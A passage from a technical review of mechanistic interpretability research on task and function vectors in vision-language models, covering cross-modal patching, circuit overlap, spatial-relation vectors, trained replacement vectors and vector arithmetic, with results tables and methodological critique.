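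Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, tested whether image demonstrations are also weak in newer models. Each problem presented several objects, including an odd one out, and the demonstrations indicated whether to name its colour or its shape. They wrote each problem once with images and once entirely in words. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% on the image version and 38.8% on the text version. With four demonstrations, it scored 63.6% with images and 88.4% with text. The gap was 18 points in Gemma-3-12B and only 4 in the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

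In the middle layers, the answer tokens in the image demonstrations attended mostly to the correct object, even when the model later answered the query incorrectly. The query's last token attended to those answers only in later layers, after the answers' own attention had become diffuse. Wang and Li conclude that the model infers the task from the demonstrations but doesn't reliably pass it to the query. This would explain a poor image-derived vector, though a token can attend to the right object without representing the rule "name its colour". They tried strengthening the query's attention to the relevant parts of the demonstrations, but this improved accuracy by about one percentage point at best, so the attention pattern may be only a small part of the problem.

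### Vectors from the original language model

Late-fusion models allow another test because their language models existed before they were connected to an image encoder. Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to each vision-language model and to the language model behind it, then compared the task vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.95 between LLaVA-v1.5 and Vicuna and 0.89 between Idefics2 and Mistral. Vectors for mismatched tasks averaged 0.58, but that baseline came from Idefics2 alone, so it is less certain to apply to LLaVA.

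They also patched the language models' vectors into the vision-language models' runs on images:

| Source of the text vector | LLaVA-v1.5 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|
| The vision-language model itself | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Its original language model | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The original language model's vectors worked at least as well. Vicuna and Mistral had no image input when they produced these vectors, so a model does not need visual training to form a vector that works on image queries. The later training apparently connected images to existing task representations and left them mostly intact.

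Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, found a similar reuse of knowledge in a more controlled setting. They froze a language model and an image encoder that had been trained without text, and trained only the component connecting the two. The training questions asked about specific categories, such as whether a picture contained a koala, and in the strictest version none asked about any of 53 broader categories, such as "animal". The models still identified the broader categories in new pictures at better than chance, so that knowledge had to come from the language model.

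The transfer failed when Xu and colleagues shuffled the specific labels across unrelated categories, so that "parrot" might go with pictures of bandages. It still worked when they shuffled labels within a category, as when "parrot" went with pictures of pheasants. The pictures within a category also had to resemble each other, so the models were not simply applying a rule that all parrots are birds. This experiment concerns facts, not task vectors, but it shows that knowledge learned from text can become usable on images through a fairly small trained connection.

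Text vectors also worked on images in Mantis-Fuyu, which learned text and images together, so reuse cannot fully explain Luo and colleagues' results. The model's accuracy with these vectors was low, at 0.31, but well above the 0.09 from text prompting and the 0.14 from always giving the most common answer. Apparently, a shared task representation can also form in joint training. The researchers say they have no definitive explanation for why it forms.

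### Instructions and conflicting tasks

Luo and colleagues also made vectors from written instructions, such as "The capital city of the country:", and patched them into image queries in Idefics2. On average, these worked about as well as vectors from five text examples when scoring ignored capitalization. Averaging the instruction and example vectors improved on the example vector alone by 18% and made the results vary less between sets of examples. The researchers suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms, while the examples clarify the form of the answer.

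Luo and colleagues also used the instruction vectors to run a version of Hendel and colleagues' conflict test, in which the prompt contained an image and one task, and the vector encoded a second task. They compared this with putting the second task in the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the input. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer attempted the second task.

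| Kind of task in conflict | First task only | Second task in system prompt | Second task patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the image's content | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Format of the answer | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Creative writing | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The vector changed the model's behaviour more often than the system prompt did, but on questions about the image's content, nearly two-thirds of the answers still did not attempt the patched task. Success rates were higher in the text experiment, even though the image experiment was scored more generously, with an answer counting even if it was wrong or addressed both tasks. The two experiments differ in other ways, but an instruction vector seems to override an explicit question about an image less reliably than a demonstration vector overrides other demonstrations.

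### Input, task and answer

Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last delimiter in each layer of Idefics2 to see how text and image examples lead to similar vectors. They found the same three phases for both. Over roughly the first half of the layers, the delimiter's state decoded to the token that represents the colon in this model. Over the next 40%, it decoded to words about the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals. In the last 10%, it decoded to possible answers, such as "Rome".

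For capitals, currencies and Latin names, the top word in the middle phase was the same for text and image examples: "headquarters", "currency" and "species". Results for the food tasks were less clear. Text examples of the flavour task decoded to "flavor" and "taste", while image examples decoded to "yes", "none" and "anger". Image patching also did badly on flavours, which is consistent with a noisier vector.

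The proportions of the phases are approximate. To draw the curves, the researchers compared the probabilities of three preselected tokens, one each for the input, the task and the answer. At every layer, one of these will have the highest probability of the three, even if the state mostly decodes to something else. The lists of top words are better evidence because they aren't limited to preselected tokens.

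The researchers also plotted hidden states from a later layer of the task phase in two dimensions. The task vectors, taken at the delimiter, grouped mainly by task whether they came from text or images, although the two food tasks overlapped. At the same layer, the states for the words and pictures in the demonstrations grouped by modality.

### Recognition followed by a textual fact

The six tasks make this convergence fairly easy. Once the model has recognised a flag as French, naming the capital is the same task as in text. Every answer is a word, and the vector does not have to specify any operation on the picture. Hojel and colleagues' image-only model had to produce a mask or a restored photograph, so its vectors had to control a visual output. Cross-modal patching doesn't test whether a vector from text could do that.

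Recognition also limits the scores. With a task vector derived from text, LLaVA-v1.5 named the correct capital for 97% of country names but only 31% of flags. The vectors come from the same kind of text prompt, so most of the difference must arise when the model processes the query. It may fail to recognise the flag, or recognise the country but fail to recall its capital.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) separated these two failures. They asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about people, places and objects in pictures, and discarded any picture whose subject the model could not name. They compared the results with those of a language model given the name in text, using the original language model where there was one. Eleven of the 14 vision-language models did worse than the language model they were compared with. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of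 the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its language model.

The language models retrieved facts partly in early layers, at the tokens of the subject's name. The LLaVA models formed a recognisable representation of a pictured subject only in middle or late layers, after that step. When Venhoff and colleagues patched the original language models' early outputs into the LLaVA models, they recovered 35% of the difference in accuracy, compared with 16% for patches at random positions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised subjects earlier and used the same sites for text and images. A patched run can have the right task and the right country and still give a wrong answer if the model recognises the country too late to retrieve the fact.

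Luo and colleagues also tried tasks whose answers are visible in the picture. They took three questions that recur in VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs: what kind of food is shown, what colour a man's shirt is, and what a man is holding. They removed the questions, so Idefics2 had to infer them from the answers. The text examples used detailed image descriptions written by another model.

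| Method | Food | Shirt colour | Object held | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image prompting | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Image patching | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Text prompting | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Text patching | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The text vector again did best, so transfer does not depend on recalling outside facts. But text prompting also worked well this time, and the advantage of patching shrank to six points. The model can therefore apply text examples to images in some tasks, even though text prompting failed on the first six. These three tasks are still familiar kinds of question with short answers in words. Work on spatial relations, such as *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), and on question answering with many examples, such as *Where and What Matters* (2025), tests the vector on more demanding tasks.

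### Different circuits for text and images

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model processes text and images with the same components, as one might expect if both lead to the same task vector. They compared circuits, which are small sets of components that account for most of a model's performance on a task. Each component was an attention head or a single neuron in a multilayer perceptron, at a particular position in the prompt.

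Researchers tested Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, each with matching text and image versions. The tasks were counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling facts, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the counting task, for example, the model had to count the trees in either a list of words or a picture. Most of the models did better with text. Qwen2-7B-VL solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems in text and 67.6% in images.

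To find each circuit, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if they replaced a component's activation with one from a prompt with a different answer. They ranked the components by this score and kept the fewest top-ranked components that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance when they replaced all the others' activations. The image circuits were about twice as large as the text circuits, partly because images take up more tokens.

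They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), as for segmentation masks but with shared components in place of shared area. They then corrected for the overlap that random circuits of the same sizes would have:

NIoU = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)

The overlap averaged only 18%, but it differed greatly between parts of the prompt: the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the query (the question about it), and the generation position (the last token, where the answer forms).

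| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Effect of swapping components between text and image circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | near zero | performance falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | little change |
| Generation | 38% | little change |

The query has nearly the same wording in both versions, so differences in wording cannot explain its low overlap. The percentages can, however, make the circuits seem to share less than they do. Without the correction for chance, two circuits of 100 components each that share 55 have an overlap of 38%. Unequal sizes reduce the figure further. A text circuit that lay entirely inside an image circuit twice its size would score only 50%.

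The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether different components perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues replaced one part of a text circuit with the corresponding part of the image circuit, and vice versa, then measured how much performance remained. The query and generation parts were largely interchangeable, but the data parts were not.

The data representations became more alike in later layers, but by then the model had moved much of the information to other positions. The researchers therefore copied the image tokens' later states back into earlier layers and ran the model again. This raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. They searched for the best layers for each model and task, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The same procedure usually helped less on text, which suggests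 that extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

### Are a shared vector and different circuits compatible?

Different heads could write similar information into the hidden state for the text and image versions of a task, as in the comparison of instructions with demonstrations. The two versions would then look alike at the delimiter but differ at the level of individual heads.

The two studies also agree on where text and images differ. Luo and colleagues found that the states of the inputs group by modality, and Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the components that process them. The task vector is at the end of the prompt, where the circuits overlap most. The swapping experiment shows that components from the text circuit can complete a run that started with an image. A vector from text would be unlikely to work on an image query if the later components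 needed a completely different kind of input.

Studies of concepts have also found separate representations with shared effects. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) worked with models that generate both text and images. They made an emotion vector, for example, by averaging the differences between matched happy and sad inputs. In the model where transfer worked best, text-derived vectors had 84% as much effect on images as image-derived vectors did, and image-derived vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text-derived ones. The main exception was left and right, which mostly failed to transfer.

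A text-derived vector can work on images without being very similar to the image-derived one. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 between text-derived and image-derived emotion vectors in Qwen3-VL. Yet injecting the text-derived vectors at image tokens raised the probability of the matching emotion almost as much as injecting the image-derived ones. Successful patching therefore shows that a model can use a vector from the other modality, but not that it forms the same vector itself. Both studies concern concepts, which may behave differently from tasks.

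It is still an inference that the two main findings are compatible. Nikankin and colleagues stated each task as a question, with no demonstrations, and did not extract task vectors. Luo and colleagues did not identify the heads that write their vectors, and they used different models. Applying both methods to the same prompts would help settle the question. If text and image demonstrations used different heads to write similar vectors, and the same later components used those vectors, the convergence would be real. If the later components also differed, a text vector might work on images only because the model has a second route to the answer that it does not normally use when the examples are images.

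## Can a task vector handle questions that depend on the details of an image?

Most of Luo and colleagues' tasks required the model to recognise one thing, such as a flag, and recall a fact about it. The answer to "What is to the left of the kettle?" depends instead on how a particular scene is arranged. The same task vector has to work for every image, so it cannot contain the answer. It can only specify the relation, and the model must find the object. Vectors extracted from demonstrations have so far helped only slightly with such questions. Vectors trained on correct answers have helped much more in some models. This shows that a model can use such a vector without changes to its weights, but not that it forms one from demonstrations.

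### Relations between objects

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Shuhao Fu and three colleagues applied Todd and colleagues' method to OpenFlamingo-4B and the more recent Qwen3-VL-4B. They built synthetic images from cut-outs of everyday objects. Each image had one object near the centre, one above it, one below, one on each side, and a sixth well away from the rest. Each demonstration was an image, the name of the central object and the name of the object in the chosen position. The prompt never named the relation, so the model had to infer it from four demonstrations and apply it to a new image. The researchers had first checked that both models could name every object when it was shown alone.

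They also used two sets of photographs from GQA, a dataset with labelled objects and relations. One set covered seven spatial relations, such as "behind" and "next to". The other covered five relations they call agentic: carrying, holding, riding, sitting on and wearing.

| Model and prompt | Synthetic | GQA spatial | GQA agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, no demonstrations | 4.8% | 11.8% | 21.8% |
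| OpenFlamingo, four demonstrations | 9.7% | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, no demonstrations | 19.5% | 21.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, four demonstrations | 26.8% | 31.6% | 57.7% |

These baselines are low. Naming one of the other five objects at random would score 20% on the synthetic images. OpenFlamingo scored lower than that even with demonstrations, and Qwen3-VL scored only slightly higher. The agentic scores are higher, perhaps because a model can guess the relation from the objects. If a photograph shows a person and a horse, "horse" is a reasonable answer even without knowing that the relation is riding.

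To find the relevant attention heads, Fu and colleagues made prompts that kept the format but did not convey a relation. Each of the four demonstrations paired the central object with a different neighbour, so that above, below, left and right each appeared once. They then scored each head by causal mediation analysis. For each relation, they summed the average outputs of its ten highest-scoring heads, whereas Todd and colleagues had used the same heads for every task. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers. Accuracy peaked with roughly six to 12 heads and declined with more.

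Other studies also find that few heads matter in visual tasks. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a handful of heads accounted for nearly all of the measured effect, and that locating an object depended on different heads from classifying it. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL similarly use different heads to locate objects and to judge spatial relations. It patched activations between runs on different images instead of using averages, so some of the heads it identified may carry facts about a particular picture.

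### Extracted and fine-tuned relation vectors

The researchers injected each function vector at the last token of a prompt containing only the query image and the name of the central object. In one test, they used ten objects that had not appeared in any of the images they made the vectors from.

| Method, new objects | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | 9.4% | 21.3% |
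| Extracted function vector | 11.0% | 23.3% |
| Fine-tuned function vector | 13.6% | 72.2% |

The extracted vectors did about as well as the demonstrations they replaced, but both scored close to random choice in Qwen3-VL and well below it in OpenFlamingo. A vector could produce scores like these by getting the model to name some object in the picture, without specifying a relation. The similarity between OpenFlamingo's four vectors also suggests that they don't specify a relation, since every pair, including "above" and "below", had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The vectors may still differ in some small but important component, because averages often share a large part unrelated to the task. Qwen3-VL's vectors were more distinct, with similarities between −0.02 and 0.56.

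Fu and colleagues also tested OpenFlamingo's vectors from the synthetic images on the GQA photographs, where they worked about as well as vectors made from the photographs. The researchers take this as evidence that the vectors encode relations in general. But a vector that only prompted the model to name a visible object would transfer just as easily. Injecting the "above" vector and counting how often the model named the object below would help distinguish the two explanations.

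Fine-tuning changed the vector v and left the model's weights alone. The researchers started from the extracted vector and adjusted it to minimise

L(v) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | pᵢ, h + v)

Here pᵢ is a prompt without demonstrations, yᵢ is the correct object, and h is the last token's hidden state at the chosen layer. The training set for the synthetic images had 1,000 examples.

Qwen3-VL's accuracy on new objects rose to 72.2%. The vector could not have stored the answers, because none of these objects appeared in training and the correct object changed from image to image. The model must have represented the layout in a usable form, and one vector at the last token was enough to direct it to the right object. The same procedure left OpenFlamingo at 13.6%, so the result depends heavily on the model. On the original objects and both sets of photographs, the fine-tuned vectors also outperformed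 the four demonstrations.

But the rise from 23.3% to 72.2% came from training on correct answers, so it is weak evidence of what Qwen3-VL had extracted from its demonstrations. Repeating the training from zero or from a random vector would show whether the extracted vector contributed anything beyond a convenient starting point. Fu and colleagues then combined relation vectors to represent diagonal positions.

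The layout of an image seems to be in the image tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on images of coloured squares, replacing image tokens with tokens from a second image in which the squares were in a different order. Replacing the squares together with the strips of background around them made the model name the square on the wrong side. The paper concluded that information about left-to-right order is spread over the background as well as the objects. A task vector therefore doesn't have to hold the layout, but the later layers need to be able to retrieve it from the image tokens.

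### Averages over hundreds of demonstrations

Images take up a lot of space in a prompt. In the four models tested in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024), each image became 64 to 256 tokens, and a prompt could have at most 8,192. To use more demonstrations than would fit, the researchers spread them over many runs and averaged the results.

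The researchers ran the model 100 times, each time with four demonstrations and a query, and averaged each head's output at the last token across the runs, so each average drew on 400 demonstrations. To choose which heads to patch with these averages, they used the same REINFORCE search as Hojel and colleagues on another 100 labelled examples. These examples had the format of the final task, usually a query without demonstrations.

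The test used two sets of questions about photographs. VizWiz contains photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. OK-VQA contains questions that require knowledge from outside the image. For prompting, the table gives the better result of using four or eight demonstrations.

| Model | VizWiz: none | VizWiz: prompting | VizWiz: vectors | OK-VQA: none | OK-VQA: prompting | OK-VQA: vectors |
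|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 35.2 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Idefics2 | 31.3 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| VILA-1.5 | 28.0 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| Mantis-LLaMA3 | 36.3 | 27.5 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 52.8 |

On VizWiz, the vectors beat prompting by 1 to 24 points, but on OK-VQA they beat it clearly only in VILA. The comparison favours the vectors because they use 500 labelled examples and prompting uses at most eight. The method was designed to use more examples, so this difference doesn't make it less useful, but the gains are not evidence that a vector contains more information than the demonstrations used to build it.

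The task is also easier for these vectors than for the relation vectors, because each query comes with a written question that specifies which detail to look for. The vector may only need to convey the kind of answer expected. In VizWiz, this includes an unusual convention, because some photographs do not contain the answer and the correct reply is then "unanswerable". A model that learned to reply this way more often could score much higher without interpreting the images any better. Huang and colleagues do not separate this effect from other improvements.

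In their classification tests, the model saw two labelled pictures of flowers or birds and had to decide which class a third picture belonged to. The two examples stayed in the prompt, and the researchers tested only classes they had not used to make the vectors. With the vectors, Qwen-VL's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 78.1% on flowers and from 56.5% to 80.0% on birds. Guessing would give 50% on both. The other models started at 83–89% and gained one to six points. Because the vectors could not identify the unseen classes, the model still had to get the visual details of those classes from the examples. The vectors apparently helped it compare the third picture with them.

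Heads chosen on one dataset also worked on another. When the researchers chose them on VizWiz and recomputed the averages for OK-VQA, VILA scored 38.3 on OK-VQA, slightly less than with heads chosen on OK-VQA itself but better than with eight demonstrations. They also adapted two earlier methods to Qwen-VL. On VizWiz, Todd and colleagues' function vectors scored 36.4 and Hojel and colleagues' visual task vectors scored 37.0, barely above the 35.2 without any vector. Huang and colleagues' own method scored 45.6, which they attribute to choosing the heads on separate examples that match the final task. However, their version of the visual task vectors also used fewer demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the heads were chosen.

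As in the image-only experiments, the values in these vectors come from ordinary runs, and only the search used correct answers. These vectors are therefore stronger evidence about the model's own representations than a fine-tuned vector, but weaker evidence than a vector taken from one fixed place.

### Vectors trained to replace demonstrations

Later methods train the values as well. One reason to expect this to work comes from how an attention head processes demonstrations. If μ is the share of attention that a token gives to the demonstrations S, the head's output is

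a(x, S) = (1 − μ) a(x) + μ a_S(x) = a(x) + μ [a_S(x) − a(x)]

Here a(x) is the output from attending only to the query's own tokens, and a_S(x) is the output from attending only to the demonstrations. The demonstrations shift the output by the last term. This shift depends on the query, so a constant vector can only approximate it.

*LIVE* (2024) imitates this shift with one trained vector and one trained weight in each layer. In *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (2025), Jiang, Fu and colleagues used a separate vector for each attention head and let its strength vary with the query. They trained the vectors to make each layer's hidden states resemble those from a run with demonstrations. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (October 2026), Xi Ding, Naichen Shi and Jiawei Zhang trained two vectors directly on correct answers instead of imitating such a run. They add these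 vectors to the tokens before the first layer.

Their comparison used 1,000 training examples per task.

| Method | Idefics2, VQAv2 | Idefics2, OK-VQA | LLaVA-Interleave, VQAv2 | LLaVA-Interleave, OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 12.9 |
| Eight demonstrations | 67.4 | 57.4 | 68.6 | 48.4 |
| *LIVE* | 69.7 | 58.2 | 75.2 | 53.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 71.3 | 59.7 | 75.2 | 55.7 |
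| Ding and colleagues | 73.4 | 61.0 | 76.1 | 55.8 |

All three methods beat eight demonstrations, and Ding and colleagues' vectors did so with only about 8,000 trained numbers. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported each method's result from the round of training that did best on the evaluation data. The gains over the first row also come partly from better formatting. On 1,585 VQAv2 questions, LLaVA's most likely next token was a formatting marker 99.1% of the time when it had no vectors or demonstrations. Yet the type of question could be identified from the same hidden states with 99.2% accuracy, so they contained information about the question that the model's output did not reflect.

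Ding and colleagues found further evidence that the vectors mainly bring out answers the model already has. They decoded the last token's state after each layer in Idefics2 and LLaVA, on VQAv2 and on a captioning task. In three of the four combinations of model and task, the correct token ranked first at some earlier layer in 33–48% of prompts but was no longer first at the output. With the vectors, it ranked first at the output in 65–70%.

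A trained vector can replace demonstrations without putting the model in the same state that demonstrations produce. Jiang and colleagues fitted their vectors to prompts without demonstrations. Adding one captioning demonstration to LLaVA's prompt lowered the score with these vectors from 134.6 to 3.3 on CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match human ones. In Idefics2, the same change lowered the score by only about one point. Ding and colleagues trained their vectors on both kinds of prompt, and their score in LLaVA fell only from 138.8 to 133.9.

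### A context vector and a readout vector

Ding and colleagues add a readout vector to the last token and to the words that introduce the answer. They add a context vector to most of the other tokens, including the question and the query image. If vector w covers N tokens, each token's starting vector e changes to

e ← e + w / √N

The division stops the context vector from having a much larger total effect just because an image has many tokens.

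The researchers applied each vector separately to Idefics2 to see what it contributes. With the context vector alone, the correct token ranked first among the possible answers more often, by 10 percentage points on VQAv2 and 14 on OK-VQA. But the model produced that token in only 0.3% of cases on VQAv2 and 10.5% on OK-VQA, usually because a token outside the possible answers ranked higher. The readout vector alone got the model to answer. Using both vectors together gave the highest accuracy.

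The context vector also made the answers depend more on the picture. When the correct answer to a yes-or-no question was "no", the model said "yes" 45% of the time with only the readout vector and 26% of the time with both vectors. Its accuracy stayed near 80% on questions where the correct answer was "yes", so it had not simply become more inclined to say "no".

The researchers then let the context vector affect later tokens in only four layers at a time. Layers 12 to 15 alone recovered 94% of the improvement on yes-or-no questions, while layers 20 to 31 recovered almost none. Layers 12 to 15 were also where the vector most increased the last token's attention to the query image. This suggests that the extra attention helps, but the vector could also improve answers by changing other things in those layers.

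A second test measured dependence on the image more directly. Ding and colleagues replaced the query image with an unrelated one and kept the question and the expected answer. This swap would hardly matter if the model ignored the image. The error rose on all three tasks, and it rose more when the context vector was present, by 0.23, 0.16 and 0.06 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). The same vector can therefore help a model use different details in different images, if the question specifies what to look for.

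On tests that required telling apart similar kinds of flowers, birds or textures, the two fixed vectors scored lower than a method with 272 times as many trained numbers in four of six comparisons, by up to 1.7 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that their vectors can only draw on classes the model already recognises, while the larger method can add visual evidence specific to each query.

### Questions that change the image's representation

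So far, the image tokens have stored details that later layers use to retrieve an answer. But a question can also change what those tokens represent. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) found this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B by placing the question before the image and examining the hidden states of the image tokens covering each object.

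Most of the images showed three coloured shapes. The questions were about how many shapes had a certain property, whether such a shape was present, or what was next to another shape. A simple classifier could predict from an object's tokens whether the question referred to that object. Its accuracy was near chance in early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer when there was no text or when the text only described objects.

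To test whether the model uses this signal, Song and colleagues compared an object's hidden states when the question referred to it and when it did not. They averaged the differences to get a vector that marks an object as relevant. If the question asks how many shapes are green and the picture has one, adding this vector to a blue shape should make the model answer two. In Qwen2.5-VL, such interventions changed the answer as intended for about 60% of counting questions and nearly all questions of the other two kinds. Random vectors of the same length did worse. A vector from one kind of question usually worked on the others, though the vector from spatial questions worked poorly on counting. Vectors from the simple shapes also worked on a set of 100 photographs.

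The questions also changed how strongly the tokens represented particular properties. The researchers made a direction for each colour and shape by averaging the states of all objects with that property and subtracting the average over all objects. The prompt "Focus on the shape of each object" moved the tokens further along the direction for the object's shape, and the corresponding prompt about colour did the same for colour. A spatial question strengthened the representation of both the colour and the shape of the object it referred to. This happened several layers after the relevance signal appeared, so the model may first select the object and then represent its properties more strongly.

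When Song and colleagues froze the states of the relevant object's tokens from a given layer onwards, the model favoured the correct colour or shape less strongly over another object's. This shows that later processing at those tokens contributes to the answer, but freezing stops all changes there, so the test can't isolate the effect of the sharpening. In a more specific test, they added the direction for a colour or shape to one object's tokens, which affected the answer more when the question was about that object.

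The relevance vector only marks an object, and the question is still in the prompt, so it is not a task vector. But the experiments show that information about a task can influence the answer through the image tokens as well as through the last token. Whether it can reach the image tokens depends on the order of the prompt, because tokens in these models can only use what comes before them. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) confirmed this in Qwen3-VL-8B, where changing the text before an image altered the image tokens and changing the text after it left them exactly as they were.

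Extracting a vector at the last token may therefore miss some of the demonstrations' effect. In Fu and colleagues' prompts for Qwen3-VL, the demonstrations came before the query image and could have changed its tokens. The run with the function vector had no demonstrations, and the vector entered at the last token, too late to affect the image. Song and colleagues did not test whether demonstrations mark relevant objects as questions do, but if they do, the extracted vector would not reproduce that marking. The marking can't be essential in Qwen3-VL, because the fine-tuned vector entered at the same place and reached 72.2%.

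Ding and colleagues add their context vector to the image tokens before the first layer, but their measurements on LLaVA before training suggest that little of its effect comes from changing those tokens. When they added one shared vector to all the eligible tokens for VQAv2, 95% of which were image tokens, the image tokens accounted for only 0.2% of the expected improvement. The context vector may draw the model's attention to the image mainly by changing the question's text tokens.

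## Can task vectors be added to make new tasks?

Task vectors can sometimes be added to make new tasks. In a language model, adding and subtracting function vectors has produced vectors for new tasks, although several combinations failed. The evidence is weaker in models that handle images. The one trial in an image-only model has no scores, and the largest test in vision-language models gave clearly positive results in only one of three models. In some of the successes, the summed vector could also have made the model divide its probability between two tasks without combining them.

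### What additivity means

Let v(A) and v(B) be the vectors for two tasks, and v(AB) the vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task. Additivity involves two claims, that v(AB) is close to v(A) + v(B) and that injecting this sum makes the model perform the combined task. The first claim does not guarantee the second, because the sum could be close to v(AB) and still lack a small component that the later layers need.

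Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which can be high for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose every task vector has a shared part c of length 10, which reflects things like the prompt's format, plus a part of length 4 for each thing it must specify. All the parts are at right angles to each other. Then v(A) = c + a, v(B) = c + b and v(AB) = c + a + b. The correct sum, 2c + a + b, has a similarity of 0.97 to v(AB), but the sum of the vectors for two unrelated tasks, 2c + d + e, still has a similarity of 0.84. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence that task vectors can be added until it is compared with the similarity of a wrong sum.

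The vectors that Haim and McNamee computed from pairs of coloured grids have the same problem. The average vector for a puzzle pointed in a similar direction to the vector for a new pair from that puzzle, but this was equally true in trained and untrained networks. Trained networks differed from untrained ones only in a stricter test, in which shuffling the cells of the correct answer widened the angle between the two vectors by 15–19 degrees in trained networks and 5–7 degrees in untrained ones.

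The second claim needs controls too. One control is to inject a sum of the same number of vectors for other tasks, which shows how much any such sum would help, for instance by getting the model to answer in the right format. Another is to inject v(A) or v(B) alone, which shows how many test items each vector can solve without the other. The result can also depend on the test prompts. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) found that, with weight-space vectors, the same merged model departed from additivity on code prompts but not on mathematics prompts.

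Adding task vectors also loses the order of the tasks, because v(A) + v(B) equals v(B) + v(A). "Double, then add one" turns 3 into 7, and "add one, then double" turns it into 8, but the summed vector would be the same for both. The experiments below mostly avoid this problem because their tasks give the same result in either order. For example, the capital of the last country in a list is also the last item in the corresponding list of capitals.

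### Combining list tasks in text

Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for three tasks: copying the first item (Italy), giving the first item's capital (Rome) and copying the last item (France). From these they calculated a vector for a fourth task, giving the last item's capital (Paris):

v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

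If each vector has a shared part, a part for the position and a part for the operation, the subtraction removes "first" and "copy". It also leaves the shared part in the result once, whereas a plain sum would include it twice.

The researchers did the same for seven other operations in GPT-J. They injected each calculated vector into prompts without demonstrations and compared it with a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task. These scores cover all test items, including those the model gets wrong when given demonstrations.

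| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Present to past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
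| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The calculated vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, though by only 0.01 on plurals. On three tasks it also beat prompting with ten demonstrations. The most striking result was on capitals, where it nearly doubled the score of ordinary prompting. The calculated vectors may do better because GPT-J infers each of the simpler tasks more reliably than the combined one, which would make the simpler tasks' vectors cleaner.

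The calculated vector almost never worked on antonyms and French. It also did poorly on past tense and plurals, where the model scored about 0.90 with demonstrations. Applying the right operation to a random item in a list of five would score 0.20, so a score of 0.29 is only weak evidence that the vector specifies the last item. But addition may not be the cause of these low scores, because the extracted vectors for past tense, plurals and antonyms did no better. French is the only task on which the calculated vector did worse than the extracted one.

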